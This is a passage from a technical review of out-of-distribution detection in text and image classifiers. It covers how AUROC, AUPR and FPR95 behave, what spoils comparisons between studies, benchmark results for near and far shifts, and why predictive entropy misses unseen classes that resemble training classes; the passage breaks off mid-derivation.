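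FPR95 and AUROC can rank two detectors differently. Arora and colleagues trained on four classes of Wikipedia entries and held back the other ten. MSP had an AUROC of 88.8%, compared with 75.4% for a score from a language model, but the language model had the lower (better) FAR95. They suggest this is because AUROC accumulates over thresholds, while FAR95 measures one point.

### AUPR depends on the mix of inputs

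AUPR is the area under the precision-recall curve. If OOD texts are the group to detect, recall is the share of them that the system flags, and precision is the share of flagged texts that are OOD. We can approximate the area by going down the ranking from the highest score, recording the precision at each OOD text, and averaging those values.

In the near example above, OOD and ID texts alternate down the ranking. The precisions are 1/1, 2/3, 3/5 and 4/7, and their average, the AUPR, is 0.71. If the test contains five copies of each ID text instead of one, AUROC is still 10/16, because every comparison has the same result as before. But the precisions become 1/1, 2/7, 3/13 and 4/19, so AUPR drops to 0.43 even though the detector hasn't changed. Random scores would give an AUPR close to the share of positives in the test, which has fallen from 50% to 17%.

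Baran and colleagues report AUPR-IN, which treats ID texts as the positives. On their two near sets, MSP performs almost equally well by AUROC and very differently by AUPR-IN:

| Near set | OOD texts | ID share of the test | MSP's AUROC | MSP's AUPR-IN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-back headlines | 48,522 | 45% | 74.2% | 71.7% |
| Tweets | 3,184 | 93% | 74.8% | 97.3% |

Since random scores would reach about 93% on the tweets, 97.3% is a modest result. KL-Matching, another method they tested, compares a text's softmax probabilities with typical ones for each class. Its AUROC on the tweets was 54.0%, barely better than chance, but its AUPR-IN was 90.9%.

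Hu and Khan treat OOD texts as the positives and use one for every five ID texts, so chance AUPR is about 17%. For a BERT classifier trained on short film reviews and tested on IMDB, they report an AUPR of 30.8% and an AUROC of 70.8% for MSP. That AUROC is only four points below MSP's AUROC on the tweets, so most of the gap between 30.8% and 97.3% comes from the mix of texts and the choice of positive class.

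An AUPR can be informative if the test has the same mix of in-distribution and out-of-distribution texts as the system will receive, but developers rarely know that mix in advance. In *probly*, a software library for measuring the uncertainty of machine-learning models, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) instead reduce the larger group in each test to the size of the smaller one, so that chance performance is 50% for both AUPR and AUROC.

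### What spoils a comparison

OOD test sets stand in for texts that nobody has anticipated, and they can't do that if researchers use them to adjust the detector. Zou and colleagues train a classifier to represent the agent, verb and object of a sentence separately, and they hide some of those representations during training. They hid 30% for two of their training sets and 50% for the other two, choosing the proportion that gave the best average detection. Their paper says that they selected all such settings by hand from AUROC and FAR95 on the test sets, but it also says that they tuned all of them on development sets, which is a contradiction.

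If they did use the test sets, their smallest gains are unreliable evidence, such as the rise in average AUROC from 99.5% for the previous method to 99.6% with their best score. Larger gains, such as the fall in MSP's FAR95 from 33.7% to 24.7%, are harder to attribute to tuning alone. Baran and colleagues avoided the problem by taking each method's settings from the paper that introduced it, although they acknowledge that tuning might have improved some methods. Another option is to tune on OOD texts from a source that does not appear in the test.

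Text length can create separation or destroy it. In an appendix, Arora and colleagues fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 on IMDB reviews and used the log-probability of a whole text as a sign that it was ID:

$$\log p(x) = \sum_{t} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

Every term in the sum is zero or negative, so the total tends to fall as a text gets longer. The IMDB reviews were full paragraphs, while the OOD texts, from SST-2, were only a sentence or two. Almost all the OOD texts therefore had a higher log-probability than the reviews GPT-2 had learned from, and AUROC was close to 0. When Arora and colleagues averaged the log-probabilities over the tokens instead of summing them, AUROC was 96.9%. If the short texts had been ID and the long ones OOD, the same flaw would have made the unaveraged score look excellent.

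Text length may affect entropy even though entropy is not a sum over words. Among Baran and colleagues' far sets, MSP had its lowest AUROC, 84.2%, on SST-2. SST-2 sentences average about ten words, like the training headlines. On Yelp and IMDB reviews, which average 133 and 231 words, AUROC was 95.3% and 96.6%. Baran and colleagues think length probably explains why SST-2 was harder.

To check whether length alone separates the ID and OOD texts, the experimenter can use word count as the OOD score. If its AUROC is far from 50%, the experimenter should compare texts of similar length. Arora and colleagues built an artificial test that partly does this. They added 25 to 200 words of unrelated text to SST-2 sentences, using Wikipedia text for the ID set and online comments for the OOD set.

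Arora and colleagues also measured how well vocabulary alone separates ID from OOD texts, by training a simple classifier on which words appear in each. It separated the film and business reviews with AUROCs of at least 99.8%, but reached only 72.0% on held-back HuffPost classes. MSP reached 78.9% on the same headlines, so the classifier's score is not an upper limit on performance, although they intended it as an estimate of one.

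Another problem arises when the OOD set contains texts that belong to a training class. Suppose a news collection has both a "parents" class and a "parenting" class, and only the first is in the training data. Many of the supposedly foreign articles would then be ordinary ID texts, and a good detector would lose marks for accepting them. If a share $c$ of the OOD set is really ID, the measured AUROC is

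$$(1-c)\,A + \frac{c}{2},$$

where $A$ is the AUROC on the genuine OOD texts. With 20% contamination, even a perfect detector can't get above 90%. Baran and colleagues' merging of similar HuffPost classes reduces this risk, and they also left the "misc" category out of their newsgroup tests because of possible leakage. One of the image sets that Hofman and colleagues use goes further. Its creators inspected 5,879 photographs one by one to make sure that none contained an object from the training classes.

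Results from a single training run can also be misleading, especially for FPR95. Across Baran and colleagues' five seeds, MSP's AUROC on IMDB reviews had a mean of 96.6% and a standard deviation of 3.1 points. FPR95 had a mean of 19.6% and a standard deviation of 18.8 points, so one run could easily have given 2% or 38%. Even the mean of five runs has a standard error of about 8 points. Results varied much less on the held-back headlines, with standard deviations of 0.3 points for AUROC and 0.8 points for FPR95.

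Adding test texts reduces sampling error but not this variation between runs. With 100 ID and 100 OOD texts and an AUROC near 75%, the standard error from sampling is about 3 points, larger than most of the differences between entropy and MSP.

Averaging near and far results hides the difference the test was meant to find. In the worked example, the average of 94% and 62.5% is 78%, which describes neither set. If we pooled the texts with nine far ones for every near one, AUROC would be 91%, and the weakness on near texts would barely show. Zou and colleagues never pair two datasets from the same task, so they don't count IMDB reviews as OOD for a classifier trained on SST-2. Their average of 94.1% for MSP with ordinary training therefore doesn't measure how well it detects a change of domain within a task.

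Results can differ widely between studies that appear to run the same test. Baran and colleagues and Arora and colleagues both fine-tuned RoBERTa-base separately on SST-2, IMDB and Yelp, and tested MSP on the other two datasets each time. Baran and colleagues' AUROC was higher in all six pairings, by 3 to 18 points. They trained for up to 100 passes over the data and stopped when validation results no longer improved, while Arora and colleagues trained for three passes at half the learning rate. The test samples also differed. Neither paper shows which of these differences mattered, so it is safer to compare detectors within a study than across studies.

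### What a high AUROC is evidence for

AUROC measures how well a score ranks two particular sets of inputs, but researchers often want to draw broader conclusions from it. In *Compact Circulant Layers with Spectral Priors*, Margaryan and Hamelryck (2026) trained small image classifiers on handwritten digits and used predictive entropy to detect pictures of clothing. A network with their compact layers had an AUROC of 0.81, against 0.62 for a standard convolutional network, and they interpret this as a sign that it predicts more cautiously on clothing. AUROC alone can't establish that, because it would also rise if the network became more confident about digits and no less confident about clothing. The entropy distributions, which they also plot, are the relevant evidence for caution. Clothing is also far from the training data, so the result is weak evidence of how well entropy detects closer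 inputs.

Hofman and colleagues use AUROC to judge how well a method measures epistemic uncertainty, which arises because the model has not learned about a kind of input. Its counterpart, aleatoric uncertainty, arises because the input itself is ambiguous between known labels. They reason that a model should know less about foreign inputs than about familiar ones, so a good measure of epistemic uncertainty should be higher on the foreign inputs. They tested this with photographs, using a classifier with 1,000 classes, and averaged three runs. Some of their results were:

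| Method | Near AUROC | Far AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 77.7% | 77.9% |
| Single network with temperature scaling | 78.8% | 80.3% |
| Dropout (100 randomised passes) | 77.3% | 78.0% |
| Bayesian neural network | 74.8% | 77.8% |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 78.3% | 82.0% |
| Density of the feature vectors | 68.1% | 79.8% |
| Credal relative likelihood | 80.6% | 82.7% |

The density method has a higher AUROC than the single network on far images but an AUROC almost ten points lower on near ones, so its score as a measure of epistemic uncertainty depends heavily on which images the experimenters chose.

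Temperature scaling is a bigger problem for the argument. It only rescales one network's logits, and Hofman and colleagues write, when discussing another task, that such calibration methods can capture only aleatoric uncertainty. Yet it did better than dropout and the Bayesian network on both near and far images, and slightly better than the ensemble on near ones. If a method that doesn't measure epistemic uncertainty can outscore methods designed to measure it, a high AUROC is weak evidence that a score measures epistemic uncertainty. It is still good evidence that the score separates these particular images, which may be all an engineer needs.

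A low AUROC is more informative, because a measure of ignorance should be higher for unfamiliar classes. Posterior Network scored only 54.7% on near images and 56.4% on far ones. Hofman and colleagues say the poor results of this family of methods support critics who doubt that these methods represent epistemic uncertainty faithfully.

Researchers can test estimates of aleatoric uncertainty more directly. Some datasets record the labels that many people gave each image, and researchers can compare a model's probabilities with the split among those labels. The split shows how ambiguous an image is, but not what a particular network has failed to learn. No similar record exists for epistemic uncertainty, which helps explain why researchers keep using OOD detection as a substitute.

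## How large the gap is on text benchmarks

Baran and colleagues provide the clearest measurement of the gap because they tested the same classifiers on both near and far text. MSP rates a headline from a held-back class as more likely to be out-of-distribution than one from a training class about 75% of the time. For a full-length film review, the figure is more than 95%. But the gap varies with the score and the training classes, and in a few tests it disappears or reverses.

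### One news classifier, five foreign sources

The ID texts are again headlines from seven HuffPost classes. The table gives each score's mean AUROC, in percent, over the five training runs.

| Score | Held-back headlines (near) | Tweets (near) | SST-2 (far) | Yelp (far) | IMDB (far) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 74.2 | 74.8 | 84.2 | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Energy | 77.6 | 84.8 | 92.6 | 98.6 | 99.6 |
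| ReAct | 77.5 | 84.5 | 92.4 | 98.6 | 99.6 |
| GradNorm | 77.2 | 81.8 | 90.8 | 97.8 | 99.0 |
| ViM | 79.9 | 89.2 | 96.0 | 92.9 | 90.6 |
| KNN | 80.1 | 92.9 | 96.4 | 99.5 | 99.8 |
| KL-Matching | 62.9 | 54.0 | 67.7 | 88.9 | 92.5 |
| DICE | 58.2 | 60.9 | 60.9 | 84.4 | 76.6 |

ReAct caps unusually large values inside the network before computing a score, and DICE ignores some of the output layer's weights. GradNorm uses the size of the gradients at the output layer. ViM combines the feature vector with the logits, and KNN measures how far a text's feature vector is from those of the training texts.

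MSP averages 74.5% on the near sets and 92.0% on the far sets, a gap of 17.5 points. In the normal model from the previous section, scores for the held-back headlines would lie about 0.9 standard deviations from those for ordinary headlines, and scores for the IMDB reviews would lie about 2.6 standard deviations away.

Baran and colleagues measured MSP, not entropy. *Out-of-domain Detection for Natural Language Understanding in Dialog Systems* found only small differences between the two on text, and entropy's advantage was largest on chit-chat and nonsense. The gap on the news benchmark would therefore probably be similar with entropy, perhaps slightly wider.

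Energy and KNN both improve on MSP for all five sets, but by different amounts. KNN puts a tweet and an ordinary headline in the wrong order in 7.1% of comparisons, down from 25.2% with MSP. For held-back headlines, the share falls only from 25.8% to 19.9%. KNN also does better on the far sets, so the held-back headlines remain about 18 points behind the far average, as with MSP.

Tweets and held-back headlines are therefore different problems, even though they are equally hard to detect with MSP. Tweets differ from headlines in sentence structure, which helps some scores detect them. Held-back headlines differ from the training headlines only in subject, and they are the hardest of the five kinds of text to detect with every score except KL-Matching, which does even worse on tweets.

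The error rates are less encouraging than the AUROCs. Here FPR95 is the share of OOD texts that a detector misses when its threshold accepts 95% of ordinary headlines:

| Score | Held-back headlines | Tweets | SST-2 | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 82.3% | 77.3% | 61.3% | 21.5% | 19.6% |
| Energy | 75.2% | 55.7% | 35.8% | 7.1% | 2.4% |
| KNN | 73.9% | 34.4% | 22.1% | 2.2% | 0.2% |

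Of the eight detectors, ViM did best on held-back headlines, but it still missed 71.5% of them at that threshold. KNN would catch almost every film review, but a newsroom is much more likely to receive headlines from a new class than film reviews.

### When unseen classes are easy to detect

New classes from a familiar source are not always hard to detect. Baran and colleagues also used 20 Newsgroups, a collection of posts to online discussion groups. They trained a separate classifier for each of three subjects, to tell apart five computing groups, four politics groups or four sport groups. They then gave each classifier posts on the other two subjects as OOD text.

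| Training classes | Accuracy on ID texts | MSP's AUROC on unseen classes |
|---|---|---|
| Seven news classes | 82.4% | 74.2% (held-back headlines) |
| Five computing groups | 89.2% | 91.5% (politics), 89.8% (sport) |
| Four politics groups | 94.7% | 94.4% (computing), 91.4% (sport) |
| Four sport groups | 97.5% | 95.7% (computing), 95.3% (politics) |

The six newsgroup results average 93.0%, slightly above MSP's average on reviews in the news benchmark. Like the held-back headlines, the OOD posts come from the same collection as the training data but belong to unseen classes. The most likely explanation for the difference in results is that posts about sport and computing have less in common than different classes of HuffPost headlines do.

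The two tests also differ in text length and classifier accuracy. The newsgroup posts average between 219 and 407 words and the headlines about ten, so the classifier has far more evidence about each post. The newsgroup classifiers are more accurate, and MSP works best with the most accurate of them, though three classifiers are too few to establish a pattern. An accurate classifier is usually confident about ID texts, so a low MSP is more unusual among them. The headline classifier mislabels more than a sixth of the ID headlines, which may explain some of the trouble with headlines.

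Length can't be the whole explanation, because short texts with unseen classes can be easy to detect. In the dialogue study, MSP reached 92.9% on unsupported requests, which are usually a sentence long. Chen, Bi and colleagues (2022) provide a more direct comparison in *Holistic Sentence Embeddings for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They used RoBERTa and the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a feature vector is from those of the training texts, adjusted for their spread. The OOD texts shared the training data's background in both of these cases, but AUROC was 83.4% on held-back HuffPost classes and 97.6% on unsupported assistant requests.

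Detectors with a high AUROC on distant subjects still make many errors. With thresholds set to accept 95% of in-distribution posts, MSP missed 28% to 61% of the out-of-distribution newsgroup posts, Energy missed 18% to 36%, and ViM missed 6% to 16%. Switching from MSP to another score helped much more here than on held-back headlines.

### Scrambled headlines

People and classifiers can disagree about which texts are close to the training data. To test this, Baran and colleagues replaced the words in each news headline with words drawn at random from all the headlines in its category. The new headlines kept their original length but made no sense.

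A reader would immediately reject scrambled headlines, and Baran and colleagues put them in their most distant group, together with foreign-language texts. MSP's AUROC was 95.1% on the foreign-language texts but only 59.0% on scrambled headlines from the seven training classes. KNN did best on the scrambled headlines, with an AUROC of 67.6%. Baran and colleagues conclude that fine-tuned language models still behave much like bag-of-words classifiers, which use the words in a text but not their order.

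Scrambling the held-back headlines made them easier to detect, raising MSP's AUROC from 74.2% to 80.5% and KNN's from 80.1% to 88.7%. But scrambling changed which words appeared together as well as their order, so these results can't show how much order alone mattered. Shuffling the words within each headline would test that more directly.

### Why older benchmarks gave higher scores

Detection looked easier in earlier studies because their OOD texts usually came from a different task. Chen and colleagues credit a 2020 paper by Hendrycks and colleagues with first showing that pretrained transformers improve detection with MSP. In 2021, Zhou and colleagues built a larger set of tests from two sentiment datasets (SST-2 and IMDB), a set of questions sorted by type (TREC-10) and 20 Newsgroups. They paired two datasets as ID and OOD only if they belonged to different tasks. They also added four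 sources used only as OOD text: translation data, image captions and two collections of sentence pairs.

Under these rules, a classifier of film reviews has to flag questions, captions and newsgroup posts, but it never has to flag restaurant reviews or reviews from another film site. Chen and colleagues point out that such tests combine semantic and background shifts. The labels, vocabulary, style and often the length change at once, and a detector can succeed by responding to only one of them. The tests also omit classes held back from the training source, the case Baran and colleagues found hardest.

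Chen and colleagues repeated these tests with RoBERTa and five seeds. MSP averaged 91.7%, close to its 92.0% on the reviews in the news benchmark, and the Mahalanobis distance averaged 96.7%. They then raised the Mahalanobis result to 99.3% by replacing the usual feature vector with an average over all tokens and layers.

The same change raised AUROC only from 83.4% to 83.8% on held-back HuffPost classes, which come from the same news site as the training data. By 2022, detectors had almost solved the cross-task tests, and this change removed most of the remaining errors there. The cross-task tests are therefore of little use now for predicting how a detector will handle near-OOD text.

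### Results from 2025 and 2026

More recent text results don't isolate the gap as well as the news benchmark does. In *Uncertainty Estimation via Hyperspherical Confidence Mapping*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned BERT on AG News, a collection of news items in four classes, and averaged the results over five seeds. They compared MSP with several newer scores, including NUQ, which is based on how similar a text's features are to those of the training data.

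| OOD texts | MSP's AUROC | MSP's FPR95 | NUQ's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short messages labelled by emotion | 97.2% | 13.7% | 97.1% |
| Yelp reviews | 90.2% | 32.6% | 97.0% |
| Encyclopedia entries (DBPedia) | 88.1% | 43.7% | 96.9% |
| IMDB reviews | 87.5% | 34.6% | 97.2% |

Choi and colleagues didn't grade these sets as near or far. The encyclopedia entries are arguably the closest, since they cover companies and athletes, which also appear in business and sports news. MSP had its worst FPR95 on these entries, but its AUROC was slightly lower on IMDB reviews. NUQ did almost equally well on all four sets. Since every set comes from outside the news collection, the experiment doesn't measure how well any of the scores would detect a held-back news topic.

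The experiment shows how much results on far text can vary. Baran and colleagues also tested news classifiers on Yelp and IMDB reviews, and their AUROCs for MSP were 5 points higher on Yelp and 9 points higher on IMDB than those of Choi and colleagues. They used RoBERTa and headlines, while Choi and colleagues used BERT and longer news items. Choi and colleagues also limited texts to 128 tokens when training their own model. If they applied the same limit to MSP, it would have cut off much of a typical IMDB review. Whatever the cause, the 9-point difference is half the size of the gap in the news benchmark.

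Arshinov and colleagues' 2026 experiments on requests to assistants and banks come closer to a graded test, with equal numbers of held-back intents, requests from another dataset and gibberish. But they combine all three groups into a single F1 score, which balances the share of OOD texts caught against the share of flags that are correct. The score ranges from 0.38 to 0.76 across four datasets when the classifier trains without OOD examples. A detector could get the same score by catching nearly all the gibberish and few of the held-back intents, or by catching some of each. Their library also sets its threshold using generated gibberish, so the gibberish in the test is probably easier to catch than unexpected text.

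In 2025, Li and colleagues tested entropy itself on text, along with MSP, the maximum logit and energy. They used BART, a pretrained transformer, which they trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. FPR95 was very high for these scores across several OOD datasets, and they concluded that the detectors mistook a large majority of OOD texts for ID ones. They didn't grade the datasets by distance either, but their result is a reason not to assume that entropy will catch a text just because it comes from a different source.

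### Exceptions to the rule

SST-2 was the hardest far set for MSP, and Baran and colleagues suspect its short sentences are the reason. Other results suggest that what matters may be how much a text's length differs from that of the training texts. When they trained on Yelp reviews instead, MSP detected the short SST-2 sentences better than the long IMDB reviews, with AUROCs of 91.6% and 79.5%.

The cross-task tests show the same pattern. Chen and colleagues trained separate classifiers on SST-2 and IMDB and tested both on the same six OOD sources, most of which consist of short texts. MSP averaged 88.1% for the classifier trained on short SST-2 sentences and 96.4% for the one trained on long IMDB reviews. Both classifiers label film reviews as positive or negative, so the difference must come from the training data, including the length of the texts.

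Length doesn't outweigh subject in the news benchmark, however. The tweets average 30 words, three times as many as the headlines, while SST-2 sentences are about as long as the headlines. MSP still did nine points worse on the tweets than on SST-2. SST-2 is therefore an exception among the far sets, but it is still easier to detect than near text.

ViM comes closer to reversing the gap. Its AUROC was higher on SST-2 than on Yelp or IMDB, the opposite of MSP's order. At a threshold that accepted 95% of ordinary headlines, it missed 86.5% of IMDB reviews but only 71.5% of held-back headlines. Baran and colleagues think ViM may have trouble with long texts when the classifier was trained on short ones. The IMDB figure has a standard deviation of 12.4 points across runs, but users of ViM still can't assume that distant text is easy to catch.

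Image benchmarks show a clearer reversal. In *RankOOD*, Denipitiyage, Karunanayake and colleagues (2025) tested MSP with three training sets, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain small photographs, and ImageNet-200. The number in each name is the number of classes. For CIFAR-100, the near images are photographs from CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, and the far images are handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. *MahaVar* (2026) reports results for the same near and far sets. The table compares these results with others from image studies and with the news benchmark, averaging over the datasets in each group where necessary.

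| Study | ID data | Score | Near AUROC | Far AUROC | Far minus near, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baran and colleagues | News headlines | MSP | 74.5% | 92.0% | 17.5 |
| Denipitiyage and colleagues | ImageNet-200 | MSP | 83.3% | 90.1% | 6.8 |
| Denipitiyage and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | MSP | 88.0% | 90.7% | 2.7 |
| Choi and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | MSP | 86.7% | 89.0% | 2.2 |
| Zhan and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Entropy | 86.2% | 88.4% | 2.2 |
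| Denipitiyage and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | MSP | 80.3% | 77.8% | −2.5 |
| *MahaVar* | CIFAR-100 | MSP | 80.4% | 77.9% | −2.5 |

The reversal is probably not due to random variation in training, since the standard deviations across Denipitiyage and colleagues' runs were below half a point. In *MahaVar*, MSP had its lowest AUROC, 74.5%, on handwritten digits, which look less like ordinary photographs than the images in either near set do.

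A different score can restore the usual order. With KNN, Denipitiyage and colleagues' CIFAR-100 networks reached 80.2% on near images and 82.4% on far ones. The reversal therefore depends on the combination of score and training data, not just on the images.

Individual networks may not follow the rule even where the average does. Zhan and colleagues' ordinarily trained networks had a standard deviation of 3.4 points on house numbers, larger than the 2.2-point gap between near and far. Some of these networks labeled house numbers with high confidence, even though none of the ten classes resembles a digit.

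The usual human judgments of near and far may be part of the problem. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* instead measures distance with CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. It combines four distance measures and clusters the datasets into near, mid and far groups. A dataset of house numbers falls in the mid group for networks trained on CIFAR and in the far group for those trained on TinyImageNet. These groups are less arbitrary than human judgments, but they depend on how CLIP represents the images, which may differ from how the classifier under test does.

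## Why unseen classes close to the training classes get low entropy

Entropy is low when one of the known labels fits a text much better than the others, which can easily happen with a text from a new class. An article about a footballer's knee operation may come from a health section the classifier never saw, but it still resembles sport far more than politics or business. A classifier with only those three labels may give sport 98% of the probability. That is reasonable if the label has to be one of the three, but a detector has to determine whether the article came from the same distribution as the training data.

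Li and colleagues distinguish "label uncertainty", which is doubt about which known label is correct, from "OOD uncertainty", which is doubt about whether an input is ID or OOD. An entropy-based detector uses label uncertainty as a proxy for OOD uncertainty, so it misses OOD inputs that fit one label well and wrongly flags ID inputs that fit several.

### Low entropy on OOD inputs, high entropy on ID inputs

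Li and colleagues trained a small network on photographs of cars and trucks, then gave it photographs of dogs. The dogs fell on the truck side of the features that separate trucks from cars, and the network confidently labelled them as trucks. Its confidence had almost the same distribution for dogs as for real trucks, so no threshold on MSP or entropy could have separated the two.

Large networks make the same error. Li and colleagues tested 14 image models on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and three OOD datasets. With thresholds that accepted 95% of ID images, MSP missed an average of 66.5% of the OOD images, and entropy, maximum logit and energy each missed more than 60%. For a ResNet-50, a standard image network, entropy missed 82.0% of photographs of new classes from a larger version of ImageNet, but only 52.2% of photographs of textures. Some textures were no easier to detect than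 the new classes, and on striped surfaces every score based on the logits did about as well as chance.

To study the opposite error, Li and colleagues used ImageNet photographs that show several things, so human annotators had accepted more than one label. These photographs are ID by definition, but the networks were much less certain about them than about other ID images. When they compared only these photographs with the new classes, AUROC was around 60%.

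In the text experiment, BART classified in-distribution sentence pairs with 96.3% accuracy. Entropy missed 95.7% of the pairs in SNLI, which come from image captions, and 82.7% of those in QNLI, which is adapted from questions about Wikipedia. Random scores would miss 95%. However, these datasets introduce a new domain or task, not unseen classes.

### Where the feature vector has to land

Pearce and colleagues give a geometric account of when softmax scores work. Ignoring the small bias terms, the logit of class $k$ is

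$$z_k = w_k \cdot h = \lVert w_k\rVert\,\lVert h\rVert\cos\theta_k,$$

where $w_k$ is the output layer's weight vector for that class, $h$ is the feature vector and $\theta_k$ is the angle between them. Where the two largest logits are equal, $h$ lies on a decision boundary, and the classifier could give either label. Entropy is high near these boundaries and falls as $h$ moves away from them.

Suppose an engineer sets the threshold to accept 95% of ID texts. Roughly speaking, the system then flags a text only if its feature vector lies closer to a decision boundary than 95% of the training data. A feature vector can fall well outside every cluster of training texts and still be too far from a boundary for entropy to flag it. A detector that estimated the density of the training texts in feature space would catch it.

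Inputs far from the training data often land near a decision boundary. They tend to produce a short $h$, which flattens the probabilities as a high temperature does. They may also contain familiar patterns in an unfamiliar combination, so $h$ doesn't point clearly towards any class.

The following example, which uses invented feature vectors, shows both effects. It has three classes whose weight vectors have length 1 and point 120° apart, close to the even spread that Pearce and colleagues found in trained networks.

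| Text | Length of $h$ | Angle from the sport direction | Top probability | Entropy, nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical sport article (ID) | 4 | 0° | 0.995 | 0.03 |
| Article from a new class close to sport | 3.5 | 10° | 0.987 | 0.08 |
| Distant text with weak features | 1 | 30° | 0.626 | 0.89 |
| Distant text with an unusual combination | 4 | 55° | 0.646 | 0.66 |
| Distant text with exaggerated sport features | 8 | 0° | 0.99999 | 0.0002 |

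A threshold of 0.5 nats would catch the third and fourth texts. The last text's feature vector lies past the training cluster in the same direction, so the classifier is even more confident about it than about real sport articles. The article from the new class has an entropy of 0.08, which is slightly higher than that of the typical sport article, but plenty of ordinary articles would have the same entropy.

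Pearce and colleagues tested whether high confidence depends on familiar patterns. They trained a network on handwritten digits shrunk to 9 by 9 black-and-white pixels, then gave it more than 100 million random images. The images it classified most confidently were noisy, but all contained features that resembled digits. Random noise rarely has such features, so it should rarely get a confident prediction, but a new class close to a training class has many of them.

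Dietterich and Guyer (2022), in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, propose that scores based on logits detect the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. If so, words like "surgeon" and "cartilage" would raise the knee article's entropy only by weakening the evidence for sport or strengthening the evidence for another label. Lang (2024), in *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition*, calls the resulting error the "familiarity trap", in which a network mistakes a new category for a similar training category with high confidence. Both works are about images, but the algebra above doesn't depend on the type of input.

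### Overlap and extrapolation

An OOD input can get low entropy if its feature vector falls outside the training clusters but far from any decision boundary, or if it falls inside a cluster. A better score could catch the first kind of input, but no score computed from the feature vector could catch the second.

Pearce and colleagues tried to measure how much each contributes. They trained image networks on five datasets and tested each network on the other four. Entropy had an average AUROC of 88.4%, and a score based on the density of training images in feature space had 92.6%. They attribute the 4.2-point gain to inputs outside the clusters and to ambiguous ID images whose high entropy makes them look OOD. They attribute the remaining 7.4 points, the gap to a perfect score, to overlap, where ID and OOD images have the same feature vectors.

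The averages combine very different results. For networks trained on pictures of clothing, overlap accounted for 1.5 points and the other causes for 9.7, compared with 17.5 and 2.0 for CIFAR-100. Having more classes, many of them related, seems to leave less empty space between clusters, though five datasets are too few to establish that.

The 7.4 points are also an upper estimate, because they include every failure of the density score. Pearce and colleagues put considerable effort into tuning that score, but a better one might have separated more of the OOD images from the training data. Their OOD images came from unrelated datasets, so the experiment didn't test near classes. Overlap is probably a larger part of the problem for near classes, which are by definition similar to something in the training data.

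We also can't assume the figure holds for text classifiers, which start from a pretrained network. When Pearce and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained image networks, the density score reached almost 100% on all five datasets, and hardly any overlap remained. Pretraining apparently supplied features that distinguished the datasets, even though the fine-tuning task didn't need them.

### Ambiguous texts that belong

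Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, distinguish epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty by whether more training data reduces it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model hasn't learned, so it is high for an input unlike anything the model has seen and falls once developers add that input to the training set. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the input itself. It is high when several labels are plausible, and adding data doesn't reduce it. For example, if a newspaper's editors file articles about football clubs' debts under sport half the time and under business the other half, training on more of them won't help a model predict which label the next one gets.

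An ideal OOD score would respond only to epistemic uncertainty. Predictive entropy mixes it with aleatoric uncertainty, and we can see how by imagining $M$ classifiers trained on the same data from different random starting points. If $p_m$ is the $m$th classifier's probability distribution for a text, $\bar p$ is the average of these distributions and $H$ is entropy, then

$$H(\bar p) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} H(p_m)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

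The term $I$, called mutual information, measures how much the classifiers disagree. It is zero if they all give the same probabilities.

In an invented example, every classifier gives the article about a club's debts a 50% probability of sport and 50% of business. For a text from an unseen class, half of the classifiers give 99% to sport and the other half give 99% to business. The average distribution is the same for both texts, with an entropy of 0.69 nats. For the debts article, all of this entropy is aleatoric. For the text from the unseen class, 0.06 nats are aleatoric and 0.64 are epistemic, after rounding, because each classifier is confident but they disagree.

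An engineer with a single classifier sees only one of the distributions. It has an entropy of 0.69 for the ordinary article and 0.06 for the foreign one, which is the wrong way round. Mukhoti and colleagues prove a general version of this. If two inputs have similar entropy after averaging, and the classifiers disagree more about the first, then some of the classifiers must give the first a lower entropy than the second. Nobody can tell in advance whether the classifier in use is one of them. (Li and colleagues doubt that even a perfect measure of epistemic uncertainty would solve detection, since it would vanish with unlimited ID data while OOD inputs would still exist.)

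Mukhoti and colleagues also show the mixing with images. They trained networks on a standard set of handwritten digits plus some deliberately ambiguous ones, and used images of clothing as the OOD data. Entropy separated the clear digits from the ambiguous ones well. But entropy on clothing could be low, high or in between, depending on the network, so it overlapped with entropy on the ambiguous digits.

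They argue that entropy does well on many benchmarks because people have curated the ID data and removed most of the ambiguity. With little aleatoric uncertainty left, high entropy usually indicates epistemic uncertainty. They trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes of photographs are seldom ambiguous, and entropy had an average AUROC of 94.4% on house numbers and 89.4% on photographs of other classes. With ImageNet as the ID data, its AUROC was about 50% on ImageNet-O, whose creators selected images because they fool classifiers.

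News and customer messages rarely fall into such clear classes. Suppose that 10% of ID headlines fit two labels and have higher entropy than every headline from an unseen class, while the other 90% have lower entropy than any unseen-class headline. AUROC is then 90%, which looks good. But a threshold that accepts 95% of ID headlines falls within the entropy range of the ambiguous ones, so it misses every headline from the unseen class. Real scores don't separate this cleanly, but the example may help explain why MSP missed so many held-back headlines in Baran and colleagues' news benchmark.

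### A limit for any detector

If ID and OOD inputs are similar enough, no score can separate them well. To make this precise, we need a measure of how far apart two distributions are. The total variation distance $t$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of inputs:

$$t = \max_A \left| P_{\text{OOD}}(A) - P_{\text{ID}}(A) \right|.$$

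It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never produce the same input.

For any score and any threshold, let $A$ be the set of inputs that the detector flags. The share of OOD inputs it catches is $P_{\text{OOD}}(A)$, and the share of ID inputs it wrongly flags is $P_{\text{ID}}(A)$. By the definition of $t$, the first can exceed the second by at most $t$. So if $u$ is the false alarm rate, the detector can catch at most $u+t$ of the OOD inputs, and never more than all of them. AUROC is the area under the curve of the catch rate against $u$, so

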